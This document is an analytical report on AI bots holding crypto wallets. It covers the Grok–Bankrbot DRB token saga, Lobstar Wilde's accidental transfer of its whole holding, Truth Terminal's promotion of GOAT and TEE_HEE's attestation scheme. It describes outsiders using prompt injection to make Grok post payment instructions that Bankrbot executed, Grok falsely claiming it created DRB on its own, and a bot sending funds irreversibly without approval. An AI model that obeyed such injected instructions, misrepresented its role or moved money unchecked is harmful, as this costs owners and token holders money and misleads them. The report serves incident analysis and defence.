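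DRB was initially valued at between $1 million and $2.5 million. It rose to $16.7 million on 9 March, after Grok posted that DRB was the first token it had proposed. It then fell by more than 64% and recovered when Grok singled it out again. Grok later described DRB as a token it had created by itself, without human intervention. BlockTempo pointed out that Bankr had deployed it, but traders preferred Grok's version. Peaster gives a peak of $38 million within three days of the launch, which is consistent with The Block's figure of more than $30 million.

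A false story about the token's origin thus helped to sell it, and the X account that spread the story was collecting fees on every sale. This would look like fraud if a human promoter did it, but there is no evidence that anyone at xAI chose the posts or wanted the fees. A language model will readily talk as though a token is its own when people keep asking it about "its" token.

Bankr had more obvious reasons to be pleased. It had promised all its revenue to holders of BNKR and another of its founder's tokens, and BNKR's market capitalisation rose from $20.1 million on 8 March to $32 million within three days. Privy counted 96,000 DRB traders in under two weeks and used the episode in its marketing. Base's team also publicised it as a case of AI "owning wallets" and "making markets".

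### The first theft and the block

Someone had already robbed the wallet by then. At 16:34 UTC on 7 March, six and a half hours after naming DRB, Grok posted an instruction that sent away about 4 ether in fees, worth less than $10,000. Peaster reports that a user had manipulated Grok into posting it. According to Deployer, whose explanation BlockTempo reproduces, anyone can trigger the payment of Clanker fees to a token's creator. Deployer said someone had done this for Grok, moving the fees into its Bankr wallet, and that Grok was then "tricked" into sending them on.

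At 19:47 UTC, Deployer announced that Bankrbot would no longer respond to Grok, to protect Grok's future fees. Deployer later told The Block that "Grok was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet and safeguard its funds."

If the block took effect at once, Grok and Bankrbot had made all 17 tokens in less than ten hours. The Block presented the measure mainly as a response to those launches, but Deployer's announcement gave the theft as the reason. The two reasons call for different rules. To stop one language model's output from serving as another's order, a company would have its bot ignore every account that a language model runs. Bankr's rule covered only one account, which was enough to protect one wallet.

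The block also made that wallet more valuable. In Peaster's view, DRB became the main unofficial Grok token because Grok could no longer launch others through Bankr. Most of DRB's rise came after the block. The wallet kept receiving fees, since these depended on people trading rather than on Grok's posts.

Nobody had decided what would happen to the money. Deployer suggested spending it on DRB and burning the tokens, which would have benefited DRB's holders. mleejr noted that only the login to Grok's X account secured the wallet and asked whether xAI would protect it. More than a year later, Deployer said the wallet had no administrator at xAI.

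### 4 May 2026: the missing block

On 4 May 2026 Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB from Grok's wallet to a stranger. An outsider had led Grok to publish a payment instruction addressed to Bankrbot, which carried it out. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) valued the tokens at between $155,000 and $200,000. Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi and Crypto Ecosystem Faces Considerable Threats from Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2026) valued them at $204,000 and called the incident the first documented case of a prompt injection draining a live wallet. But there had already been a case involving Grok and Bankrbot fourteen months earlier.

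Bankr had stopped ignoring Grok. Deployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a block on Grok's replies written directly into its code, and that its developers had not carried the block over when they rewrote the agent. Developers can easily lose such a rule in a rewrite because the new version handles ordinary customers as well as the old one did, and the omission matters only when Grok next posts an instruction. An automated test that sent Bankrbot a payment request from Grok's account and checked that the bot refused would have exposed the problem before release. It is unclear when the rewritten agent went live, so Grok's wallet may have been exposed for days or for months.

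In BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr said that it does not hold the wallet's keys, that the wallet belongs with Grok's X account, and that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". Deployer added that neither Bankr's staff nor xAI's controlled the wallet as such.

This fairly describes who could sign in, but it does not explain the theft. The attacker could not log in to Grok's account or change its password, but did influence one reply. That was enough only because Bankr's software accepted any reply from the account as an order from its owner, a rule that neither X nor xAI had made. Who stored the key matters little, since Privy's design let Bankrbot, the executing agent, obtain a valid signature without holding the key.

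The wallet's permissions had also changed before the theft, although reports differ on how. BeInCrypto says the attacker first widened the wallet's transfer rights, whereas CryptoSlate says the wider rights were already in place. If BeInCrypto is right, this was the second time an outsider had changed what Grok's wallet was allowed to do, and Bankr's system had not required the account holder's consent.

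Bankr restored a stricter block on Grok and pointed customers to some optional controls, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on an account's replies on X. CryptoSlate describes these controls as already available at the time of the theft, while BeInCrypto reports them as new. Either way, they could hardly have helped here, because a wallet that no one looks after is protected only by its default settings. To change those settings, someone at xAI would have had to sign in to a service that xAI had not signed up for and manage a wallet it had never asked for.

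### Whose money was it?

The recipient sold the DRB quickly and deleted the X account within minutes. About 80% of the funds later came back, leaving between $31,000 and $40,000 outstanding. Some reports described the remainder as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected this and called the episode theft. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details.

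The negotiations were odd because it was unclear who had lost the money. The tokens had come from a wallet assigned to Grok's account, which suggests that they belonged to xAI, if to anyone. But according to BeInCrypto, the funds went back to Bankr, which had just said that it did not control the wallet. Deployer then proposed to discuss the missing 20% with the DRB community, whose members had bought tokens on the market and had no obvious claim on the creator's fees. xAI does not seem to have taken part.

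DRB's holders did suffer from a fall in the token's price. ThreatCluster, whose summary appears to be machine-written, reports a temporary drop of 40%. The idealised pool described earlier suggests that a drop of this size is plausible.

Assume that DRB has Clanker's standard supply of 100 billion, so that the attacker sold 3% of it. BeInCrypto valued those tokens at $174,000 when Bankrbot sent them, which puts the market capitalisation of DRB at $5.8 million, about 85% below its peak. With ether at about $2,140, that is roughly 2,710 ether. If the pool had started at 10 ether, the price had risen 271-fold. The price in such a pool varies with the inverse square of the number of tokens in it, so the pool now held

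1 / √271 ≈ 6.1%

of the supply. The attacker's sale would have raised this to 9.1% and cut the price to (6.1 / 9.1)² ≈ 45% of its previous level. That is a fall of 55%. The attacker would have received about 54 ether, or $117,000, which is only two-thirds of the quoted value.

DRB's real market probably had more money in it than this pool, which would explain the smaller fall. But the 40% fall still cut the token's market capitalisation by about $2.3 million, more than ten times what the attacker took. Holders who waited for the price to recover lost much less than that, and those who sold in a panic got nothing back when the attacker returned the 80%.

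### Fourteen wallets and an explanation from a bot

On 19 May 2026 Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its users' wallets. It suspended all swaps, transfers and launches, and promised to reimburse every loss. The next day Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, attributed the thefts to misplaced trust between Grok and Bankrbot, and many news outlets repeated this. In its database of hacks, SlowMist lists the same cause and describes a method like the one used on 4 May.

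Yu Xian's source was weaker than the coverage suggested. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) reproduces the original Chinese post, which attributes the explanation to a reply by @bankrbot itself. The reply described the cause as a "social engineering exploit targeting the trust layer between automated agents". Yu Xian then commented that the attack appeared to be aimed at Grok and Bankrbot.

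Bankr's bot was answering customers at the time. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) describes it telling one victim that their balances were already at zero and that nobody could reverse the transactions. The explanation that Yu Xian quoted may therefore have been a language model's reply to a question, perhaps drawing on the publicity about 4 May. If so, SlowMist and the press treated a bot's reply as a company statement. Bankr's own announcement of 19 May gave no cause and promised updates.

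The explanation also fits poorly with Bankr's description of its wallets. An instruction from Grok's account should move money only from Grok's wallet, and Bankr said it had restored the block on Grok two weeks earlier. If the two bots were to blame, Grok's replies would have had to get past the restored block and then empty wallets belonging to 14 other accounts.

Bankr's advice to victims suggests another possibility, that the attacker stole their private keys. Bankr told them to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device with a new seed phrase (the list of words that generates a wallet's private keys), and check their computers for malware. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that one victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to the affected Bankr account, which suggested to him that the attacker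 had obtained the keys in some other way. A thief with the keys could sign transactions without involving either bot. Bankr may have given the advice only as a precaution, and neither key theft nor prompt injection has been proven. The thefts of 19 May should not count as a third failure between Grok and Bankrbot without better evidence.

Outlets gave two figures for the loss, $150,000 and $440,000, which measure different things. Bitcoinist reports that some users said they had lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and that nobody had confirmed a total. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* (2026) gives $150,000 as the loss from all 14 wallets. Yu Xian found $440,000 in three addresses linked to the attacker, and SlowMist's database lists that figure as the amount lost.

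Both figures can be right if one wallet lost $150,000 and the other 13 lost a total of $290,000, or about $22,000 each on average. But the balance of a thief's addresses is an imperfect measure of a theft, because it can include money from elsewhere and miss money the thief has already moved. The Merkle gives a third figure of at least $170,000. This may be a confusion with the DRB taken on 4 May, which was worth about the same amount.

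### An ordinary fault, or a gap between two companies?

The table shows what each party could control at each stage. xAI bought X in late March 2025, so X and Grok had the same owner by the last two stages.

| | March 2025 | 4 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok's replies and login | Grok's replies and login | Nothing relevant, unless Grok was involved |
| Bankr | Whose posts its bot obeyed, and who counted as a token's creator | Whose posts its bot obeyed, and how much one post could move | The wallet service, and the power to suspend it |
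| X | Whether both bots could post | Whether both bots could post | Whether both bots could post |
| Users and attackers | domin chose to have a token; a thief prompted the transfer of the fees | The attacker prompted the payment | The wallets' owners controlled their own logins and devices; the attacker's method is unknown |
| Token holders | Their own trades | Their own trades | Their own trades |
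| Who paid | Grok's wallet, about 4 ether; late buyers of DRB | Grok's wallet, the missing 20%; DRB holders who sold at the lower price | Bankr, under its promise to reimburse users |

On one reading, this was an ordinary access-control fault at Bankr. Bankr let a reply from an account authorize spending that account's money, and it applied this rule to an account that composes replies at strangers' request. It learned on the first day that this was dangerous and fixed it in just over three hours without help from xAI, but it later lost the fix. Software companies often reintroduce old faults in this way, and it mattered little that both programs used language models.

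The alternative is that the fault lay in how the two companies' products worked together, which was nobody's job to check. An xAI engineer testing Grok would find that it answered a harmless-looking question, and a Bankr engineer would find that the bot obeyed the account that owned the wallet. Both tests would pass, because the danger appears only when the products are considered together. xAI did not need Bankr's service, and Bankr had no evident duty to tell xAI about changes to its software. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) reflects this division by naming both companies among the alleged developers of the system involved.

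This second account works well for the morning of 7 March 2025. Grok had been answering the public on X for less than a day, and few people at either company can have thought about what would happen if its replies reached a bot with a wallet. The account does not work for May 2026, because by then the earlier theft was public knowledge and journalists had written about the wallet's growing balance, which anyone could look up on the blockchain. Bankr's software could also have read the stranger's post that Grok was replying to, since both were in the same public thread.

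xAI could have done more as well. It could have stopped Grok from addressing payment bots, or signed in and emptied the wallet. But a filter on what Grok posts would have been a weaker safeguard than Bankr's block, because attackers can keep trying. Suppose that Grok refused 99% of attempts to make it post a payment instruction, and that each attempt was independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

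1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. A rule that Bankrbot ignores Grok does not depend on how cleverly someone words a request, and it works every time for as long as it remains in the code.

The fault on 4 May was therefore mainly Bankr's. Its loss of one rule was enough to cause a theft because xAI had no safeguard of its own and apparently no one watching the wallet. Grok had answered a user and Bankrbot had followed an instruction from the wallet's own account, as their makers had built them to do. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an entry that AI software wrote for the organisation's incident monitor, nevertheless attributes the theft to the "AI system's malfunction".

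Bankr's restored block applies only to Grok's account. Every other X account that interacts with Bankrbot still gets a wallet automatically. If one of those accounts belongs to a bot that repeats what strangers ask it to, the money in its wallet is safe only if the bot's operator knows the wallet exists and has turned on the optional switch.

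## Lobstar Wilde: one bot answers a stranger's request and sends everything it holds

On 22 February 2026, about ten weeks before the larger theft from Grok's wallet, a bot on X called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip a stranger about $300 but instead sent 5% of all the LOBSTAR tokens in existence. One program read the stranger's post, decided on a payment and signed the transaction, with no other bot involved. The case therefore helps to separate the risks of pairing bots from the risks of giving a single bot a wallet.

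Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, built the bot on OpenClaw, the program that most Moltbook agents also use. On 20 February, Pash gave it an X account and a wallet holding $50,000 worth of SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, with the goal of turning this into $1 million. Pash told it to "make no mistakes" but otherwise left it free. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Pash advised other developers to shape an agent's personality and desires and avoid telling it what not to do.

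Within hours, strangers had created LOBSTAR without asking Pash. They named the bot's wallet as the recipient of trading fees and sent it about 5% of the supply. The bot then repeatedly picked someone begging in its replies, bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent that person the tokens and posted a cutting remark. Each purchase produced trading fees, some of which came back to the bot's wallet.

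A user called treasure David wrote that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment, and gave a wallet address. At 16:32 UTC the bot sent 52.4 million LOBSTAR to that address and replied, "If he died tomorrow I would laugh. Please send updates." Soon afterwards it posted that it had meant to send four dollars but had sent its entire holdings. The transfer included all of its LOBSTAR but none of the SOL that Pash had supplied.

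### A slipped decimal or a lost memory?

An X user called Branch proposed an explanation the same day. According to HodlFM (2026), a crypto news site, Branch calculated that 4 SOL would have bought 52,439 LOBSTAR and pointed out that the bot had sent 52.439 million, exactly a thousand times as many.

A blockchain records amounts as whole numbers of a token's smallest unit, and software must apply the right number of decimal places to convert between units and tokens. LOBSTAR has six decimal places, so one token is a million units, while SOL has nine. (Branch's post attributes the nine to USDC, a dollar-linked token, which appears to be a mistake.) Software that applied SOL's nine places to a payment of 52,439 LOBSTAR would send 1,000 times too many units, or 52.439 million tokens.

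Pash gave a different explanation a day later in a post-mortem, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash. It attributes the loss to a crash and does not mention a unit error. OpenClaw keeps an agent's memory in several places. One is the current conversation, which the language model reads as it works. Others are the notes and identity files on disk, which load at the start of every session and which the agent can also search. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to disk, then summarises the older part of the conversation.

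On the night before the transfer, the bot tried to use a tool whose name exceeded a limit of 200 characters. The company supplying the language model rejected the message and every later request that contained it. OpenClaw could not summarise the conversation, because that also required sending it to the model. The bot had been silent for more than six hours when Pash found the error and started a new session, which discarded the old conversation.

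Pash then told the bot to catch up by reading its past exchanges. From these the bot learned its habit of tipping beggars, but not that it already held 5% of all LOBSTAR, which it had never written in its notes. When treasure David asked for money, the bot bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance only afterwards, and found 52 million. It mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent all of it.

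The crash is plausible. A bug report reproduced by SynapseAI, a site that collects fixes for agent errors, describes a similar fault in OpenClaw, in which a malformed tool identifier makes a session impossible to load or summarise. According to a version of OpenClaw's documentation from after the event, automatic summarising starts when a conversation nears or exceeds its length limit, so a badly named tool call would not trigger it.

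Pash's explanation also accounts better for the amount. According to every report, the bot sent all the LOBSTAR it had, which is what it would do if it thought its entire balance was the tip. For Branch's theory to be right, a mistaken multiplication of a $300 tip would have to match that balance exactly, an unlikely coincidence.

The factor of 1,000 is less striking than it looks. LOBSTAR's price rose from $0.0038 to about $0.011 around the time of the incident, so a thousandth of the bot's holding was worth between $200 and $577. 4 SOL was worth an estimated $320 to $366, which falls within that range, so the two amounts were bound to match at some point. At the time of the transfer, the whole holding was worth about $250,000, and a thousandth of it came to roughly 3 SOL.

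But at that price, $300 should have bought about 63,000 tokens, and Pash's account doesn't explain why the bot accepted 52 million as the result.

A unit error could fill this gap if it happened when the bot read its balance, before it composed the payment. ForkLog (2026) allows for this by describing Branch's theory as a misreading of a raw figure from an API, the interface through which programs exchange data. If the software had applied nine decimal places to the balance, the bot would have seen 52,439 tokens, a believable result for a purchase of that size. If it had remembered the gift, it would have expected a much larger number. In this form the two explanations are compatible, because the bot would have lost its memory of the gift and the unit error would have made the balance look normal.

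There is no direct evidence for this combination, though, and Pash writes that the bot saw 52 million. If that is the number the software returned, the model didn't misread it but failed to compare it with the price. The log of the bot's tool calls would settle the question. The bot's own posts are not reliable enough to do so, since it claimed it had meant to send four dollars when the request was for 4 SOL. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, argue that in general an agent's own account is not enough to decide what went wrong.

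### Why a bot should not rely on memory for its balance

Pash blames the loss on the 200-character limit. OpenClaw also had no step that saved an agent's memory before a crash. Pash writes that the usual save before summarising is meant to catch things like balances, so a similar save before a crash might have preserved the bot's balance. But the bot would still have had to choose to record it, which it had not done until then.

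Ordinary summarising also loses information. *Lost in Compaction* tested how well summaries preserve instructions that a user gives during a session, such as not to delete emails without confirmation. On average, only 17% survived. The test didn't cover facts such as a wallet balance, but a developer would have little reason to expect those to survive much more often.

A remembered balance may also be out of date, because anyone can send tokens to a wallet at any time. The blockchain always has the current balance. If the bot had read its balance before and after buying and sent the difference, it would have tipped the right amount even without remembering the gift.

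### $441,000 on paper, $40,000 in hand

Reports valued the tokens at between $250,000 and $450,000. The bot put the value at a quarter of a million dollars. According to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*, the tokens were worth about that much when the bot sent them and about $442,000 after the story had spread. HodlFM gives $441,788 as the value at the time of the transfer. That figure came from a page showing the transaction, and such pages often recalculate a token's value at the latest price, so HodlFM may have reported a later value as the original one.

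The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and got roughly $40,000. The idealised pool described earlier shows why the sum was so small. If a pool contains SOL worth *S*, and someone sells tokens with a quoted value of *V*, the seller receives

*V* × *S* / (*V* + *S*).

The proceeds can never exceed *S*, however many tokens the person sells. Proceeds of $40,000 imply that the pool held about $48,000 if *V* is $250,000, or about $44,000 if *V* is $441,788. Either way the pool held less than $50,000, so the choice of headline value makes almost no difference to what the tokens could fetch that afternoon.

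In this model, the sale would have cut LOBSTAR's market capitalisation from $4.8 million to about $120,000, but HodlFM reports a low of around $600,000. Other holders may have sold before the recipient did, or buyers may have pushed the price back up before anyone recorded the low.

The price then recovered quickly. SolanaFloor reports a market capitalisation of about $13 million within 24 hours and $42 million of trading. Someone who had kept the tokens for a day could probably have sold them for far more than $40,000.

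Pash's title puts the loss at $450,000, but Pash had paid nothing for those tokens. According to the post-mortem, fees had raised the wallet's value above $300,000 by the end of the weekend. The people who clearly lost money were holders who sold during the crash.

### Was it staged?

Some X users suspected a publicity stunt. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story*, quotes one who claimed that the recipient had moved the $40,000 to another wallet that already contained $50,000. HodlFM reports instead that the receiving address already held about $50,000 before the transfer. If either version is right, treasure David did not need 4 SOL for a medical bill.

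None of this connects the recipient to Pash. The $50,000 matches the sum Pash had put into the bot's wallet, but it is a round, approximate figure. An earlier payment between the two wallets would be real evidence of a connection, but nobody appears to have found one.

Pash and the bot benefited. The account had 17,000 followers by the end of the day, and the bot joked that the mistake was its best advertising. But any spectacular blunder would have attracted attention, so the benefit is weak evidence that someone planned the transfer.

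The quick sale is harder to interpret. An accomplice who expected publicity had good reason to wait, since the same tokens were soon worth about $550,000 on paper. But a fake accident would have been a convenient way to turn the gifted tokens into cash, because if the bot had sold them openly, LOBSTAR's buyers might have fled. That would have been a risky plan for $40,000, when the fees were bringing in much more and depended on continued trading.

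An accident is more likely than a stunt, because it requires only a known kind of crash and a careless balance check, while a stunt would require a partner, and no one has identified one. Still, the main evidence for an accident is the account of the person whose bot was collecting the fees.

### What one bot can do alone

The bot understood treasure David's request well enough, although the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), another machine-written entry in its incident monitor, attributes the loss to a misinterpretation. Pash at first suspected a prompt injection and then ruled it out. The post contained no hidden instruction, only a sad story and an address, and it worked because the bot habitually paid people who asked.

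No person directly chose even the tip that the bot intended to send. The user treasure David named a sum and a recipient, but the bot's software decided to pay, and to use LOBSTAR instead of SOL. Pash had chosen only to give a bot money and let it amuse itself. The transfer was an unusual execution error because software had also chosen the action that went wrong.

Pash had apparently limited the possible loss by funding the wallet with $50,000. Strangers then added tokens worth several times as much on paper, just as trading fees had filled Grok's wallet without xAI deciding to fund it. An operator therefore can't cap what a bot can give away just by funding it with only as much as they can afford to lose.

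The bot could also make an irreversible payment without any check. Pash knew about the gift and had exchanged messages with the bot on Telegram earlier that day, so it could have asked Pash for approval. Requiring approval for every $300 tip would have spoiled the experiment, but requiring it only for payments above $1,000 would not have affected the usual tips. Hua and colleagues include a cap on each payment among the rules that a program can check from an agent's records. Such a cap would have worked here without anyone knowing what the bot meant to do, as long as it did not rely on the bot's own arithmetic.

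Pash kept the experiment going. In the hours after the transfer, the bot paid people about $500 each for tasks such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone, and refused to pay three others who sent fake evidence.

### What a second bot adds

Pash had written the bot's instructions, given it the wallet and kept its logs, so Pash could publish an account of the whole sequence by the next day. In the thefts from Grok's wallet, xAI and Bankr each had only some of this control and information.

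A second bot can also hide who is asking. A rule about payments to strangers would have applied to treasure David, who was a stranger to Lobstar Wilde throughout. The person who emptied Grok's wallet in May 2026 was also a stranger to Bankrbot, but Bankrbot received the order as a post from the wallet's own account.

Another difference is that Aether and Clanker kept prompting each other, while Lobstar Wilde's mistake ended with one transaction because the tokens went to a person, who sold them.

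A second bot may also add to the publicity. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025), a study of Farcaster, presents DRB as an example of "AI-to-AI token interaction" and credits its launch with a 37% rise in the number of users linking crypto wallets to their accounts. However, the paper dates that launch ten days late, and LOBSTAR drew $42 million of trading in a day with only one bot involved, seemingly because traders wanted a good story about a machine.

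Splitting the work between two bots could make payments safer. A separate payment service could have refused when Lobstar Wilde tried to send 52 million tokens to someone who had asked for 4 SOL. But Bankrbot had the same chance to refuse a transfer ten weeks later, and it sent the 3 billion DRB.

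## Truth Terminal and the GOAT token: was a person in charge?

Truth Terminal, a bot that began posting on X in June 2024, helped make the GOAT token worth more than $1 billion on paper. It only wrote posts, which led people to launch and buy the token. As far as anyone has shown, it never signed a transaction, whereas Lobstar Wilde and Bankrbot had access to wallets and used them. Truth Terminal's operator, Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, seems to have decided which of its posts the public saw.

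### From two chatbots to a token

In March 2024 Ayrey set two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, talking to each other endlessly and published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. According to a 2025 Pirate Wires profile, Ayrey's prompts steered one copy towards consciousness and self-awareness, while the other simulated a computer. In one of the site's roughly 9,000 conversations, the models invented a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early internet. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that Ayrey wrote up the religion in April in a spoof research paper, with Claude as co-author.

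Ayrey then tried to train a model to imitate Ayrey's side of such conversations. Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, describes it as a version of the openly available model Llama 70B, trained on about 500 megabytes of data. A coding error filled the data with exchanges in which Claude had refused to go along with something Ayrey said. The resulting model was much cruder than Ayrey had intended and kept bringing up goatse. Ayrey gave it an X account anyway, and in July the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

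In October the bot began posting about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus and promised to continue until the species existed. On 10 October an unidentified person launched a token with that name and the ticker GOAT on pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a token. Ayrey denied any part in the launch. According to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey said someone had tagged the bot in a post about the coin, and the bot had then started promoting the coin. Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* reports that holders coaxed the bot into further posts until it wrote that it endorsed GOAT. The token's market capitalisation rose from $4,000 to $19 million, then to about $450 million within two weeks, and eventually to $1.3 billion.

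| Step | What software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite Backrooms | Two Claude models wrote the conversations | Ayrey wrote the prompts and published the results |
| Truth Terminal | A Llama model wrote the posts | Ayrey trained it and opened its account |
| Launch of GOAT | Supplied the name, in a post | A stranger created the token |
| Endorsement | The Llama model wrote it | Holders prompted it, and Ayrey reportedly approved the bot's posts |
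| Rise in price | Nothing essential | Traders bought |

A person launched GOAT by hand. The following month, Clanker's software launched LUM by treating a post as an order to create a token. The person who launched GOAT could have ignored the bot's posts, and so could everyone who bought it. These human choices make the chain harder to investigate than the ones on Farcaster, because the ledger can't show whether a buyer would have bought GOAT without the bot's endorsement.

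### Who wrote the posts, and who chose them?

On 20 October the bot misspelled "groups" as "grouops", and some traders took this as proof that a human was writing the posts. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that GOAT fell nearly 60%, to $0.21, and lost more than $150 million in market capitalisation. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling gets worse the more of X it reads, because it imitates the posts. The price partly recovered, to $0.39.

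The typo was poor evidence, since a person who only approves posts doesn't need to type anything. Better evidence had been public since July, three months earlier, when Ayrey wrote, "there's no unsupervised posting yet." On the day of the typo, X users described the bot as semi-autonomous in a note preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), and said that its creator curated and posted what it wrote. Blockworks also reported that Ayrey approved the posts. Two days after the typo, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, still introduced the bot as an autonomous chatbot that produced its content independently.

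Ayrey said that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that Ayrey did not insert messages into its prompts. This is compatible with the reports of approval, because the bot could write a post without deciding whether to publish it. In the interview with Agnew, Ayrey describes selecting "branches", which are alternative continuations the model produces from the same text, and steering towards the more novel ones.

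Selection can give a person a lot of control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model praises a certain token in 5% of its drafts. Someone who reads 20 drafts before choosing one will find at least one such draft with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The person who selects which of the bot's drafts to post can make the account promote the token on most occasions, or never, without writing a word. That person has less control when the drafts are all alike. Soon after GOAT's launch, Ayrey complained that every one of the bot's branches was "coin shilling", or promotion. He could not then have selected a post about anything else, but he could still have posted nothing.

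### What approval makes a person responsible for

If Ayrey read and approved the endorsement of GOAT, then he directly chose to publish it, much as a newspaper editor chooses to print a reader's letter. The editor didn't write the letter and may disagree with it, but is still responsible for printing it.

A person who approves a post is also answerable for the effects they could have foreseen, and what they could foresee changed quickly. On 10 October, few people would have expected a joke about a new token to lead to a billion-dollar valuation. By 21 October, a spelling mistake had halved the price, so anyone approving another post about GOAT knew it could cost strangers money.

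Ayrey's role in running Truth Terminal does not make him the creator of GOAT, which a stranger launched, or responsible for each decision to buy it. Nor does it make him responsible for the thousands of other tokens that, according to Pirate Wires, fans and scammers made in the bot's honour.

The protection that approval offers depends on what the reviewer is looking for. Ayrey was looking for novelty, and a post can be novel and funny while misleading the people who trade on it. Pirate Wires reports that the bot once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Either Ayrey approved that post, and the review didn't stop an outsider from bullying the bot into advertising a token, or some posts were going out unreviewed. Ayrey later added a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with crypto, and was still holding back some of its posts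 in 2025.

By the time of the endorsement, the experiment's subjects included people who were spending their own money and had not agreed to take part. Ayrey called the experiment a study in "memetic contagion", or how ideas spread, and might reply that vetoing the endorsement would have spoiled it, but that only explains why someone would let the post through.

### Ayrey's holdings and the bot's fortune

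During the panic over the typo, Ayrey disclosed holding 1.25 million GOAT, then worth about $490,000, and said that none of it had been traded. *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven 'Terminal of Truths'* (Hoang, 2024) quotes Ayrey's reason: "I have too much alpha on how it works internally." Alpha is traders' slang for an information advantage. Ayrey's was unusually large, because someone who reads a bot's drafts and decides which to publish can buy a token before publishing the bot's praise of it.

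Refusing to trade deals with that problem, but holding the tokens still gave Ayrey a financial interest in what the bot posted. At that day's price, a 10% rise in GOAT would have added $49,000 to the value of Ayrey's holding. IQ.wiki quotes Ayrey as hoping to benefit from the token but ruling out trades on inside knowledge. The promise not to sell also lasted only until Ayrey published a roadmap, a research paper and an artist's statement, and Ayrey controlled the timing.

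Blockworks estimated that Ayrey and the bot together held about 0.3% of all GOAT, all of it received as gifts. The token's price and market capitalisation imply a supply of roughly 1.06 billion, so the bot's share was about 1.9 million GOAT.

Ayrey said at the time that the wallet holding the bot's money was under Ayrey's control. The Daily Dot could not tell whether the bot interacted with the wallet, and noted that whoever controlled the wallet had moved most of Andreessen's bitcoin through a series of others. According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, the bot had answered Andreessen's offer with a made-up bitcoin address. Ayrey set up a real wallet and corrected the post before Andreessen paid. Otherwise, the grant would have gone to an address nobody had the key to.

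*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that systems able to acquire, manage and spend resources are a new class of AI. Truth Terminal fits only the first part of that description, because its posts attracted the money but Ayrey managed it.

Ayrey planned to hand the wallet to a legal entity, in effect a trust, that would hold the assets for the bot. Reports of what followed are hard to reconcile. All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, an unsigned article that appears to describe the situation in late 2024, valued the wallet at about $37.5 million and said that withdrawals needed approval from both Ayrey and a "Truth Terminal council". GOAT could have made up only a small part of that sum, since 1.9 million tokens were worth about $2.4 million even at the peak. Most of the rest was presumably promotional gifts from other people.

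Pirate Wires reports that in January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation that lets the bot enter into contracts through human custodians. But MDZ wrote in 2026 that the bot had earned $66 million and could not spend any of it because no legal framework existed. This seems inconsistent with a foundation that can sign contracts, and with MDZ's own report that the bot's first purchase was $1,000 of image generation, paid to Ayrey. The foundation seems to exist, but it is unclear whether it has received the assets. Even if it has, people will decide what to spend, guided by the bot's stated preferences, and one of those people has been selecting the bot's public statements.

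### TEE_HEE: proving that nobody is typing

Members of the AI company Nous Research and the crypto group Teleport/Flashbots built another X bot, TEE_HEE. They thought Truth Terminal's real weakness was that Ayrey couldn't prove it was autonomous, and their announcement calls an agent without such proof "a very sophisticated puppet". They argue that a promise not to interfere isn't proof, because a developer who has seen a password can't prove they have forgotten it.

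Their solution was a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer where a program can run without even the machine's owner being able to read or alter it. The developers gave the program inside the TEE the login to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one that only the program had. It then did the same with the X account, switched that account to the new email address, and removed any linked phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions. The wallet was easier because the program generated the secret key inside the TEE and never sent it out.

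Outsiders can check this through *remote attestation*. The hardware issues a signed certificate containing the name of the X account and a fingerprint of the running software. Anyone can compute a fingerprint from the published code and compare the two. If they match, only the published program controls the account, and no person can be using its password.

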